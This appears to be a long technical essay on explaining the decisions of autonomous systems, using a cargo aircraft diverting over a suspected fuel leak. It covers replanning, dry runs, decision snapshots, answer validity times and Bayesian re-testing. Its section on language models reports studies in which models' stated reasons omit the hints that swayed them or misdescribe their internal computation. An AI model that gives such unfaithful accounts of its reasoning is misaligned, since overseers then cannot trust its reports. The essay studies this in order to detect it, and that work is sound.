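A hybrid system combines continuous changes, such as fuel use during a flight, with changes that happen at one moment, such as a decision to divert. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies contrastive replanning to these systems. The test problems include a car that must cover a set distance and stop, a generator that must run for a fixed time while drawing on spare fuel tanks, and a solar-powered planetary lander.

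One planner replanned the car problems in less than 0.1 seconds whenever it found an answer. Successful runs on the generator problems took 0.07 to 14.5 seconds. Another planner took 28 to 115 seconds to produce new plans for the lander, too long to meet the cargo aircraft's deadline. Several questions about the car and the generator produced no plan within one hour and 4 gigabytes of memory.

Sometimes the user's suggestion is better than the original plan. The car's first plan took 32 units of time, but when Sarwar's program required a later braking action, the planner found a plan that took 18. An explainer that finds a better plan has to report it and must not invent a defence of the first one. Finding the best alternative takes longer, because the program has to replan repeatedly with tighter limits. In a web-based version of the tool, this search averaged 59 seconds for the car and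 98 seconds for the generator.

If the planner finds no plan, there may be none, or one may exist that it missed. No general procedure can determine which for every hybrid system. Sarwar therefore uses a program that solves a slightly easier version of the problem, in which every limit is loosened by a small amount, initially 0.01. If the goal is out of reach even then, no plan within a chosen number of steps can reach it in the real problem. If the goal is within reach in the easier version, the program tightens the limits and tries again, but it may finish without a conclusion.

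Such proofs can take far longer than planning. For one question about the car, the program took 0.3 seconds to rule out plans of up to 10 steps. For another, it took 9 minutes for up to 10 steps and 67 minutes for up to 13. It had not finished ruling out longer plans after 48 hours.

A simpler proof is often available for the cargo aircraft. Suppose the operator asks whether any slower flight could reach A with the reserve intact, and the best possible speed saves 60 kg of engine fuel. Under the leak hypothesis, that raises the fuel on landing from 60 kg to at most 120 kg, still 30 kg short of the reserve. The true figure would be lower, since a slower flight gives the leak more time. This calculation takes almost no time and rules out every slower flight at once. When no such shortcut exists and the search finds no plan, the explainer should report "I found no plan for A in 20 seconds" rather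 than "A is impossible".

### Dry runs for "Why can't you?"

An operator who asks "Why can't you land at A?" has named a specific action, so the explainer can test that action without searching for a new plan. The rover in the nuclear waste store would use the same method to explain that it can't go to Waypoint X because the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that the explainer has to identify which of the agent's plans matches the question before the agent can evaluate that plan, and that developers will probably have to modify the agent to support both steps.

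On the cargo aircraft, the explainer gives its disconnected copy of the planner a snapshot and one action, and the copy returns a list of the constraints that the action would break. One evaluation takes 400 milliseconds in the earlier timing example, and the time is predictable because the evaluation involves no search.

Luckcuck and colleagues also propose dry runs as a safety test. Before anyone connects the agent to a robot, an inspector could ask, for each safety rule, about an action the rule should forbid. The test is easy to understand, but it covers only the actions the inspector thinks of. If the agent refuses to visit Waypoint X, the inspector still doesn't know whether it would refuse to visit Waypoint Y. A mathematical proof about the agent's program can cover both.

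The dry run should check every constraint instead of stopping at the first one broken. If X is too close to a drum and also in an area of high radiation, moving the drum would not make X acceptable. The operator may also be wrong to assume that the aircraft can't do what they asked about. If the action passes, the explainer must report that it is possible and then use the trace to find out why the planner preferred something else. A failed dry run rules out only the version tested. If the direct flight to A fails at one altitude, only replanning can show whether it would succeed at another.

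### Surrogate models

A neural network that estimates the probability of a leak has no rules or plans to consult, only thousands or millions of numerical weights. Engineers can run the network on many recorded flights, store each input with its output, and fit a decision tree to the pairs as a surrogate model. A decision tree is a series of simple tests, so the explainer can follow it for the current flight and turn the tests into a sentence such as "The left gauge is falling faster than the engines burn fuel, and the right gauge is not." In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) used surrogate models to build explanations in ordinary language.

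Fitting the tree is slow but happens before the flight, and following it takes milliseconds. The tree may misdescribe the network, however, even if the two usually agree. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded decisions were diversions. A tree that always predicted "continue" would match the network 99% of the time but could not explain any of the diversions. Engineers should therefore measure agreement separately for each decision that operators are likely to question.

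A tree can predict the network's decision correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. If most leaks in the recorded flights happened in cold weather, the tree might test the temperature while the network relies on the gauge. If the tree and the network reach different decisions for the current flight, the explainer should report that it has no explanation.

Engineers can avoid the problem by using the tree itself as the controller. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a neural network, extracted a decision tree from it and used the tree in its place because they could verify the tree. The path through the tree is then the actual cause of the action. This may be practical for a leak estimator with a dozen inputs but would be much harder for software that interprets camera images.

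### Language models

In the safer of two possible roles, a language model only handles the words. The explainer computes the fuel comparison and passes the figures to the model, which puts them into a sentence. The model can also translate the operator's question into a form the other methods accept.

A language model lets operators speak in their own words. An operator under pressure may say, "That gauge has been playing up all week, are you sure about B?" The remark contains a report about the gauge, a doubt about the leak and a request to compare two airports. The model can identify all three, whereas a menu of fixed questions would force the operator to separate them. The model can also use the conversation so far to interpret "And if we slowed down?", and it can phrase the same result differently for a remote operator and an air traffic controller.

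The model may still distort a correct result. For example, "We would land at A with 60 kg" gives the correct figure but omits "if there is a leak". A program that only checks the numbers against the computed answer would accept this sentence, so it should also check that both hypotheses appear, and use a fixed sentence if either is missing. To guard against a misread question, the answer can begin by repeating it, as in "Why B rather than A: ..."

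In the riskier role, the model produces the reason itself. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how well such reasons match the actual causes of a model's answers. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. A model that switched to the suggested answer when given the hint had evidently been influenced by it, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may no longer be typical.

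In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model that explains a diversion could likewise give the textbook reason for diverting instead of its actual reason.

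Some driving models write out their reasoning and plan the car's path in the same network, but this doesn't guarantee that the words match the driving. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the path depends on the words. Removing the written reasoning hardly changed the quality of the planned paths, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered it sharply. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a step towards the path. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also measured nearly identical driving scores with and without their language model, which shows that a car can drive about as well without the words.

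Training can make a model's stated reasoning match its actions more closely. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved this consistency by 37% in its driving model. But consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness. A car that says it is slowing for a cyclist, and then slows, is consistent even if it actually slowed for a red light.

A generated reason can still be useful if nothing else is available. If a driving model mentions a pedestrian who isn't there, its supervisor learns that the model's perception may be faulty. But the cargo aircraft's explainer can consult a decision state, so it doesn't need a generated reason. A system that must rely on generated reasons should label them as unverified unless they have passed tests of faithfulness.

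### Ambiguous questions

Every method so far takes the meaning of the operator's question as given. "Why did you turn?" is ambiguous if the aircraft has turned twice, once around a storm and once towards B. "Why don't you go back?" might refer to A or to the departure airport.

Mota and Sridharan's robot asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. If someone tells it to pick up "the yellow object" and there are three, it looks first for features that would leave the fewest matching objects, then for questions that mention the fewest features. The three objects are all medium-sized, so it asks about shape. If several questions remain, it ranks the features by a weighted sum of two scores, one for how much people like to use the feature and one for how well the robot can detect it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, colour scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 and shape scores 0.36.

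The robot can also use background knowledge to guess what an instruction means. When told to put a mug on "the yellow object", it rules out the duck, which has an irregular surface, and the cylinder, which has something on top, then asks whether the person means the yellow block. In tests on simulated scenes with 2 to 10 possible objects, the robot typically needed one question, while a method that chose features at random needed at least two. Using background knowledge also made its final answers more accurate. These tests measured the choice of question and did not involve operators under time pressure.

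Ruling out impossible meanings works for instructions but can lead to misreading "why" questions. An operator who asks "Why don't you go there?" may well mean an airport that the aircraft has classified as out of reach. If the explainer removed that airport from the list, it would discard the most likely meaning. For questions about rejected options, the explainer should keep the impossible ones and favour those that the operator mentioned recently or that were in the original flight plan.

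A clarifying question also takes time, and in the cargo aircraft's schedule each exchange takes up to 50 of the 300 seconds available for discussion. The explainer should therefore ask only if the possible meanings lead to different answers. If the operator asks "Why B?" without naming an alternative, Winikoff's procedure works out the answer for every alternative the agent could have chosen at that point and combines the reasons. This avoids the extra exchange but makes the answer longer. The explainer can usually cover two possible meanings in one message, but if there are five, a short question such as "Do you mean the turn at 14:02 or a later one?" is probably quicker.

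### Which method for which question

The cargo aircraft needs several of these methods because none covers every question its operator may ask. In each case, a language model can interpret the question and phrase the result.

| Question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Why are you diverting?" | Trace, or a proof if the planner uses logical rules | The record repeats a false belief |
| "Why B rather than A?" | Trace with a contrastive filter, then replanning under each hypothesis for the fuel figures | The comparison gives a reason that the planner never used |
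| "Why don't you slow down to save fuel?" | Trace to see whether the planner considered it, then replanning | The operator takes a timeout as proof that no plan exists |
| "Why can't you land at A?" | Dry run that checks every constraint | The test covers only one version of the flight |
| "Why do you believe there is a leak?" | Trace or proof; a surrogate model if a neural network made the estimate | The surrogate gives a different reason from the network's |
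| "Does the roll trim show the left wing getting lighter?" | Direct reading of the data, with the trace to show whether the estimate used it | The answer gives the reading but ignores the operator's doubt |
| "What if you head back towards A for ten minutes?" | Dry run under each hypothesis | An average hides the case in which B goes out of reach |
| "What would change your mind?" | Repeated dry runs with changed inputs | The search stops before it finds the smallest change |

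## Tying each answer to the decision in force

A correctly computed answer can become stale and mislead the operator if the aircraft changes its decision while the explainer is working or the operator is listening. An unfaithful answer, such as one that wrongly attributes the diversion to weather, was never an accurate account of the decision. Checking an answer against the latest data catches a stale answer but can miss an unfaithful one.

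Language-model agents make similar mistakes. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as arranging a dinner for several people in simulated versions of real cities. In some tasks the world changed while the agent worked, and a restaurant that had been the right choice became unavailable. Performance was 70.3% lower in one changing setting and 79.3% lower in another than on the same tasks in a fixed world. The agents' main weakness in the fixed world was making claims without evidence, while in the changing world they often failed to look for new information.

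### What a snapshot contains

To guard against both faults, the explainer needs a fixed record of the decision, which the snapshot provides, and a way to compare that record with the present.

| Contents | In the fuel case | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and control-cycle number | 14:02:10, with the number of the cycle | Matches the decision to the monitor's record and the operator's question |
| Software version | Versions of the estimator, planner and monitor | Lets the ground copy reproduce the decision |
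| Sensor values and their sources | Gauges: 1,110 kg. Fuel flow since take-off: 1,230 kg. Roll trim, marked as unused | Shows which data the decision rested on and which it ignored |
| Hypotheses and probabilities | Leak 0.80, gauge fault 0.20, from equal starting odds | Answers "Why do you believe there is a leak?" |
| Active constraints and their origin | 150 kg reserve (hard), from the company's fuel policy | Shows who could change the rule |
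| Options considered, with scores | Margin at A: −90 kg or +180 kg. Margin at B: +260 kg or +480 kg | Answers "Why B rather than A?" |
| Monitor's verdict | Turn towards B approved unchanged | Shows whether the aircraft did what the planner requested |

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes a similar record for warehouse robots. The record links each detected object to the sensors that detected it, and stores each action with its alternatives and the conditions that would have changed the choice. In one example, a robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the log records that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. The explainer can then answer "What would change your mind?" by looking up the stored conditions.

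The monitor's entry needs as much detail as the planner's. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a log with one entry for every verdict, containing the software version, the driving conditions and synchronised inputs. It also shows that a log which records failures without their type can lead assessors to dangerously overestimate the software's reliability, even when they try to use the log cautiously. A monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and the two failures need different repairs.

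Deleting rejected options saves space but can leave a system unable to answer some of an operator's questions. The explanation generator in Garlan's *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (2021) takes the alternative plans and their scores as inputs, so the robot can report that Corridor B would save a minute but raise the probability of a collision from 0.05 to 0.2. The method in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) traces each planned action back to its sources of information but leaves out the alternatives, so it cannot answer questions about actions that are not in the plan.

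Storing the options takes little space. Suppose the cargo aircraft's planner compares 40 options, and each needs 2 kilobytes for its scores and any constraints it breaks. Together they take up 80 of the snapshot's 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 megabytes over a flight if the decision changes 20 times. Full routes would take more space, so the planner could store those only for the best few options.

Operators and inspectors also ask why the aircraft did nothing, and snapshots taken only when the decision changes are not enough to answer that. An extra snapshot every ten seconds would add 72 megabytes an hour, which is easy to store on board but too much for the slow radio link. The aircraft can keep the extra snapshots and send one only when it is needed to answer a question.

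Storage is expensive for a large fleet. Temel's robots produce 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision and make ten decisions a second, so 100,000 of them would generate over 30 petabytes in six months. Temel proposes keeping everything for 24 hours, and after that only summaries of routine decisions and full records of flagged ones. On the cargo aircraft, any question from the operator should flag the decision automatically.

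A complete record can still be wrong. Temel reports that investigators could reconstruct 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions, but a decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains an action, its alternatives and a reason, even a false one. Temel also chose the rates at which the simulation introduced logging failures, so the score largely reflects those rates.

### From question to delivery

When a question arrives, the explainer links it to one snapshot. The operator's screen shows each snapshot's number with the decision and attaches that number to any question about that decision. If the operator asked "Why B?" just as the aircraft switched to a third airport, C, an explainer that used the newest snapshot would look for reasons to fly to B in a decision to fly to C. For a question about a past event, such as "Why did you turn at 14:02?", the explainer uses an older snapshot.

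The explainer then computes the answer, including any replanning or dry run, from that snapshot alone. Adding a newer wind reading halfway through would mix old and new data, which copying the decision state is meant to prevent.

Before delivery, the explainer checks whether the same decision is still in force and compares each fact in the answer with the live state. It should look for changes that affect the answer, rather than any change in a number. For example, if the predicted fuel on landing at B has dropped from 410 kg to 406 kg, B still keeps the reserve, so the change doesn't affect the answer. *Explainable Planning* (2017) makes a related point about plans. When an unexpected current delays an underwater vehicle, its operators may need an explanation of why the plan still holds, rather than a new plan every time conditions differ from the forecast.

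The check has three possible outcomes:

- The explainer delivers the answer if the decision and the cited facts still hold.
- It amends the answer if a fact has changed but the decision has not: "At 14:02 I put the chance of a leak at 80%. It is now 60%, and B is still the destination."
- It withdraws the answer if the decision has changed: "The destination is now C. My answer about B no longer applies." It can then offer the stored reason for C.

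Statements about the past need less checking. "At 14:02, A failed the reserve rule if there was a leak" remains true whatever happens later, while "A fails the reserve rule" may not. The explainer should therefore give the time of the decision, state the reasons for it in the past tense, and describe the present separately. An inspector will mostly want the account of the past, but the operator needs both.

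An amended answer needs another check, and in a fast-changing situation this could go on indefinitely. After one amendment, the explainer should send only the current decision and its stored short reason. It should also keep watching the facts after delivery and send a correction if one of them changes while the operator could still act on it.

### How long an answer stays true

*XABPs* is about software that runs business processes, but its list of open problems includes one that affects aircraft, namely when to discard outdated explanations. For a fact that depends on a shrinking physical margin, *XABPs* (2025) leaves open a question that simple arithmetic can answer:

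validity time = margin ÷ rate at which the margin shrinks

Suppose at 14:20 the aircraft is still flying to B, and the left gauge has been falling faster than predicted. If there is a leak, the aircraft would now reach B with 120 kg above the reserve, and this margin is shrinking by 6 kg a minute. The answer "B is within reach with the reserve intact" then holds for 120 ÷ 6 = 20 minutes, until 14:40. An answer that takes 20 seconds to compute and 10 seconds to hear uses little of that time. The explainer can include the expiry time in the answer so the operator knows when to ask again.

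Suppose the operator asks whether the aircraft will stay clear of nearby traffic. The distance between the two aircraft exceeds the required minimum by 0.6 nautical miles, and this margin is shrinking by 0.1 nautical miles a second, so the validity time is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 seconds. If the explainer takes 4 seconds to produce the answer "We are keeping the required distance", the margin is down to 0.2 nautical miles when the operator starts to listen. The answer takes 5 seconds to hear and becomes false after 2 seconds. By the end, the aircraft are 0.3 nautical miles closer than the minimum allows.

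A live check just before delivery would not catch an answer that expires before the operator can act on it, because the answer is still true at that moment. The explainer has to compare how long the answer will stay valid with how long the operator needs to hear it and act on it. If there isn't enough time, it should report the trend or the action instead, as in "Traffic closing, climbing now."

The explainer should also subtract the age of its data from the validity time. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of British airspace that replays recorded radar data, which gives each aircraft's position every 6 seconds. In the traffic example, the whole margin could disappear between two such positions.

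Dividing by the present rate also assumes that the rate won't increase. If a growing leak could plausibly reduce the margin at B by 10 kg a minute, the explainer should say the answer holds for 12 minutes instead of 20. An answer that contains several facts expires when the first of them does. Some facts have no margin to divide. Someone could close the runway at B at any time, and a probability can jump when new evidence arrives. For these, the explainer has to rely on the live check and on corrections after delivery.

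### Testing whether an answer is faithful

None of these checks would expose an explainer that gives true but irrelevant reasons. To test whether a stated reason produced the decision, engineers can change the conditions it describes in simulation. Suppose the explainer attributes the diversion to a probable leak and the reserve rule. If engineers make the simulated left gauge fall only as fast as the engine burns fuel, the aircraft should continue to A. If they then restore the fault and change something the answer left out, such as the weather at A, the aircraft should still divert. Had the explainer attributed the diversion to the weather, these two runs would have proved it wrong.

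An experiment with driving models shows why the run with the uncited factor is essential. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, took videos recorded before road accidents and hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their driving decisions mostly when the cause was hidden. One model with three billion parameters changed its decision in 45.7% of cases with the cause hidden, 45.7% with an irrelevant object hidden and 45.8% with background hidden. The first figure alone would have looked like a response to the cause. Training the model to write about what would have happened without the cause made it change its decision more often, but no more selectively.

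When a driving model writes a reason before it plans a path, testers can also edit the reason to see whether that model uses it. Song and colleagues' comparison of separately trained models could not show this. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons of four already trained models. Because any new wording may shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

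On one dataset, deleting the stated reason moved the path of the model AutoVLA 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Negating the reason moved it less than 1% as far, and a freer rewrite with a different decision moved it 8% as far. AutoVLA seems to need some text but to make little use of its meaning. Even so, when its text gave a left or right direction, its path matched in 187 of 202 scenes. Changes in meaning moved the path of Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 more, at 14% to 19%, but its path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes.

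Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that even a perfect match between words and actions would not prove faithfulness, because a model can write a fully consistent account and still compute its action without using that account.

The cargo aircraft's explainer writes its answer after the decision, so testers would learn nothing about the aircraft by editing the answer's words. They have to change the cause it cites, and the test can go wrong if traces of that cause remain. When Manalu and colleagues removed objects from camera images, they discarded any image that still showed signs of the object, such as the glow of a missing car's tail lights. In the fuel case, if testers made the gauge steady but the roll trim still indicated a lighter left wing, the two would contradict each other. A planner that uses both might react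 to the contradiction instead of to the missing leak.

Even a clean change can mislead testers when a decision has several sufficient causes. Suppose the runway at A is also closed. If testers repair only the gauge, the aircraft still diverts because of the runway, and if they reopen only the runway, it still diverts because of the fuel. Each test suggests that the changed factor didn't matter, although either factor was enough to cause the diversion. Testers can find such cases by also changing factors in pairs. With ten factors, testing every single change and every pair takes 55 runs, or 22 seconds at 400 milliseconds each, while testing every possible combination would take about 7 minutes.

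The right answer also depends on how the planner works. If it stopped examining A as soon as A failed the reserve rule, it never checked the runway, and fuel alone produced the decision. If it checked both fuel and runway, the answer should name both. Testers cannot tell these cases apart by simulation because the aircraft flies to B in both, so they also need the trace.

Changing uncited factors shows their effect only within the range tested. A small change in the wind may have no effect, while a larger one would make B unreachable. Some uncited factors should change the decision. An engine failure would alter almost any plan, but a sensible answer to "Why B rather than A?" doesn't mention that the engine is working. Testers should therefore vary uncited factors within their normal range and treat background conditions separately.

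Replaying recorded flights tests the explainer on real data. Engineers load each snapshot into the software version used on that flight and check that the software makes the same decision again. If it doesn't, the snapshot lacks an input or the software behaves partly at random, and answers computed from that snapshot are unreliable. But leaks are rare, so a year of recordings may not contain one.

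Replay also fails once a simulated decision differs from the recorded one. If a repaired gauge sends the aircraft to A, the recording contains no data from that route. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with monitors, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. A simulation has to fill in what would have happened, and the result depends on its model. Keane and colleagues distinguish accuracy, a close match with recorded data, from fidelity, a realistic and sufficiently complete representation. A simulator that reproduced every fuel reading accurately but omitted the effect of lost fuel on the roll trim would be useless for testing answers about the trim.

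### The same record for investigators

An investigator can use the snapshots to reconstruct the decision, but also needs to know what the operator was told. For each question, the record should contain the snapshot number, the answer, the result of the live check, the time of delivery and any override that followed. Winikoff cites legal scholars who list explanations previously given to the user among the information that could matter in a liability case. If the operator overrode the diversion because of a stale answer, the record would show it.

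The best-known proposal for such a recorder in robotics is the "ethical black box", which *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) attributes to Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Like a flight data recorder, it stores what happened, but it also stores the robot's internal states so investigators can find out why the robot made a wrong decision. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) includes high-level decisions among the data to record.

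*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Each record has a date and time, and may contain sensor readings, motor commands, text exchanged with the user, and a code for the robot's decision. A separate field records the time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. The cargo aircraft needs a similar field, because a five-second difference between its clock and the one on the ground could make a stale answer look valid.

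The draft would not be enough for the cargo aircraft's explainer. It makes recording the reason for a decision optional and has no standard fields for probabilities or rejected options, although manufacturers can add their own. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, which could erase the start of a long flight. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a robot would violate this principle if it consulted its own recorder to answer questions. The explainer avoids the conflict by using the copy on the ground.

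The draft also provides little protection against tampering. Each record ends with a non-cryptographic checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents. It can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters a record can compute a new checksum.

A stronger design gives each record a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that is practically impossible to reproduce with different contents. Each hash calculation includes the previous record's hash, so changing one record invalidates every later hash. Someone who controls the whole recorder could still recompute all the hashes, so the aircraft should regularly send the latest one to an independent party on the ground. This protects against later changes to the record, but not against false readings recorded from a faulty gauge.

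*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of an ethical black box in a staged accident. Volunteers acted out a scene in which a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton scuffles with a colleague and later drops a box on himself. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen the scene, interviewed the others and studied the data from the recorder, which logged 12 values per second.

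At the time of the second accident, every value dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, and the organisers had in fact disconnected it. They were less certain whether the worker had pushed his colleague in the scuffle. The record contained no arm movements at that moment, which suggested he had not, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the recorder. The investigators recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when those sensors fail. A snapshot should likewise mark a missing sensor value as missing, because a zero in its place could be mistaken for a real reading.

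## Letting a question reopen a hypothesis or a constraint

Suppose the explainer looks up the roll trim for the operator and finds it unchanged, so the left wing is not getting lighter. This counts against a leak, but the 0.80 does not yet reflect it. The explainer can use its gated path to the aircraft to request a new test of a hypothesis or constraint, and only the result of that test can change the flight.

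### From a doubt to a test

A re-evaluation takes up to five steps:

1. The explainer finds the hypothesis, constraint or option in the snapshot that the question challenges.
2. It decides whether the question brings new information, points to a test that nobody has run, or only asks for a reason.
3. If there is something to test, the estimator or planner works it through on a copy of the decision state.
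4. If a different plan results, the aircraft submits it to the monitor.
5. The explainer reports the outcome as upheld, revised or undecided.

Meanwhile the aircraft continues towards B, and if the steps take too long, it lands there.

To identify what a question challenges, the explainer needs information about what each part of the decision is based on. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a robot with three models: a fixed database about objects and actions, beliefs about the current state of the world, and rules for what each action requires and causes. The same division suits the cargo aircraft. The belief that there is a leak concerns the current state, and sensors can test it within minutes. The figures for the engine's fuel consumption at each speed come from performance tables, so doubts about them should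 go to the engineers after landing.

The explainer can answer "Why B rather than A?" from the record, but the remark about yesterday's false readings adds information, and the question about trim suggests a test that hasn't been tried. An operator who asks "Why B?" for the third time probably has a doubt, even if the question doesn't state it. The explainer can then offer a test, such as "I can check the leak against the roll trim. Do you want that?"

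Working on a copy prevents unfinished results from affecting the controls. The live estimator receives a new probability only when the test is complete. The planner then starts from the aircraft's current position and fuel, because both have changed since the snapshot.

Because the monitor checks only physical safety, the planner's reserve rule has to keep the aircraft from turning back too early.

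"Upheld" means the test finished and the decision stands. "Undecided" means the test ran out of time or could not distinguish between the hypotheses. As in the requirements drawn from EASA's objectives, the reply gives the new probability whatever the outcome, because a decision can be upheld with much weaker support than before.

### The leak hypothesis, with numbers

Bayes' rule determines how far a test result should move the odds:

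new odds = old odds × P(result if leak) ÷ P(result if gauge fault)

The odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a leak. Suppose the designers know from trials that, over this period, the trim stays unchanged in 10% of leaks and 80% of gauge faults. Gusts or uneven fuel use can shift the trim even when there is no leak. The new odds are 4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 to 1, so the probability of a leak falls to 0.33.

A faulty gauge is now twice as likely as a leak, but the diversion stands because A is acceptable only if the probability of a leak is 5% or less. A good report would be: "The diversion is upheld. The trim is unchanged, which lowers the chance of a leak from 80% to 33%, but A is acceptable only at 5% or less."

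The tank also has a backup probe that the estimator has not yet read. Suppose the probe reads normal in 5% of leaks and 95% of gauge faults. The estimator now reads it, the reading is normal, and the probability of a leak falls to about 0.026. The planner may now reconsider A, provided the aircraft can still reach it with the reserve.

| Evidence counted | P(result if leak) | P(result if gauge fault) | Odds of a leak | Probability of a leak | Decision |
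|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left gauge only | | | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | Divert to B |
| Trim unchanged | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 : 1 | 0.33 | Diversion stands |
| Backup probe normal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.026 : 1 | 0.026 | A may be reconsidered |
| Error: trim counted three times, no probe | 0.1 each time | 0.8 each time | 0.008 : 1 | 0.008 | A wrongly reconsidered |

Multiplying the two results together assumes that they are independent given the true hypothesis, so if there is a leak, an unchanged trim must not make a normal probe reading any more likely. This assumption would fail if both readings passed through the same data unit and the unit had frozen, since it would keep showing the values from before the leak. Suppose that possibility raises the chance of a normal probe reading, given a leak and an unchanged trim, from 0.05 to 0.5. The final probability of a leak is then 0.21, and the aircraft should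 continue to B.

The figures for each test matter as much as the readings. If the trim actually stays unchanged in 30% of leaks, the two tests together leave the probability at 0.07, which is still too high for A. Engineers should check whether a decision to turn back would still be right given plausible errors in these figures, and the aircraft should not turn back on a result that only just passes.

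The last row of the table shows the effect of counting one observation repeatedly. Each count divides the odds by eight, so three counts take the probability from 0.80 to 0.008, although only the first adds evidence. The software could easily make this mistake if the operator asks about the trim three times in different words. It might also treat "The trim looks flat to me" as an independent report when the operator read it from the aircraft's own data.

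To avoid the error, the estimator should label each piece of evidence with its sensor and the period it covers. When a new item arrives, it should recalculate from the starting odds and use every item once. A second trim reading ten seconds later is new, but it is so closely correlated with the first that it should barely change the odds.

### Tests that change the flight

The aircraft can read the trim and the probe without changing course, but some faults show up only during a manoeuvre. Engineers call such a manoeuvre active diagnosis. *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*, by Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues, describes the NASA flight in which a failed altimeter forced a drone to change its plan.

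The drone had a barometric altimeter, GPS and a simulated laser altimeter (LIDAR). About 120 seconds into the flight, the ground station made the LIDAR fail. The diagnostic software detected that the three heights disagreed but could not determine which instrument was wrong. Decision Maker looked up a suitable test and ordered a climb of 4 metres. The LIDAR reading stayed constant during the climb, which identified it as the faulty instrument.

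That diagnosis changed the constraints and therefore the plan. The drone could no longer complete its survey, which required precise heights. It had three possible landing pads. To reach the southern one, the drone needed the LIDAR to cross a fence. Every route to the north-western one crossed airspace reserved for other drones. Decision Maker selected the third, although the approach was more complicated.

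An operator's question could start the same sequence of test, diagnosis and new plan, though no question triggered the climb. Decision Maker keeps only the current branch of its search in memory, so an explainer would need another program to record why Decision Maker rejected the first two pads.

Decision Maker treats a test as an action with its own conditions. For example, it would not order a diagnostic climb under a bridge. It also predicts the drone's state after an action before adding that action to the plan. The cargo aircraft needs a stricter rule, that a test must be safe whichever hypothesis is true. Opening the valve between the wing tanks would break this rule. It might reveal where the fuel is going, but if there is a leak, it could let fuel from the intact tank run into the leaking one.

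### Which constraints can give way

An operator may accept the diagnosis but object to a constraint by asking, "Why can't you land with less than 150 kg?" Whether the aircraft should reconsider the constraint depends on where it came from.

| Origin | Example | What a question may start | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The fuel needed to reach A | A new estimate from current wind and weight | Nobody |
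| Regulatory or company rule | The 150 kg reserve; airspace reserved for others | A request to whoever has authority | That authority, for this flight, on the record |
| Assumed | "The leak will continue at its present rate"; "the runway at A is open" | A new test or a check with the source | Nobody needs to; evidence decides |
| Preferred | Deliver to A; avoid turbulence | A new plan with different priorities | The operator, within set limits |

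A question cannot change a physical constraint, but the figure the aircraft uses for it may be wrong. The 900 kg of fuel needed to reach A depends on a wind estimate, so a question about the wind can justify a new calculation. If the result is 870 kg, the aircraft has corrected its estimate, but the fuel it will actually burn has not changed.

A rule about reserves is different because somebody could relax it. Lowering the reserve to 50 kg would make A acceptable without any new evidence about the leak, and the aircraft would then probably land with 60 kg. This could tempt an operator under pressure to deliver, so the request should go to someone with the authority to change company policy. The explainer should include the expected fuel on landing in the request.

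Some constraints depend on a hypothesis. In the NASA flight, the fence blocked the southern pad only because the LIDAR had failed. If a second test had shown that the LIDAR was working, that constraint would no longer have applied. The snapshot should record which hypothesis each constraint depends on, so that a question about the constraint can lead to the right test.

Sarwar's method finds the constraints worth discussing when no plan exists. It looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of conditions that cannot all hold together but would be compatible if any one were removed. If we take the cargo aircraft's engine consumption as given, one such set is "land at A", "there is a leak" and "keep 150 kg in reserve". The operator can give up the preference for A, ask for a test of the leak, or ask the company about the reserve, but asking about the weather or the engine would not help.

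### Whose model should change

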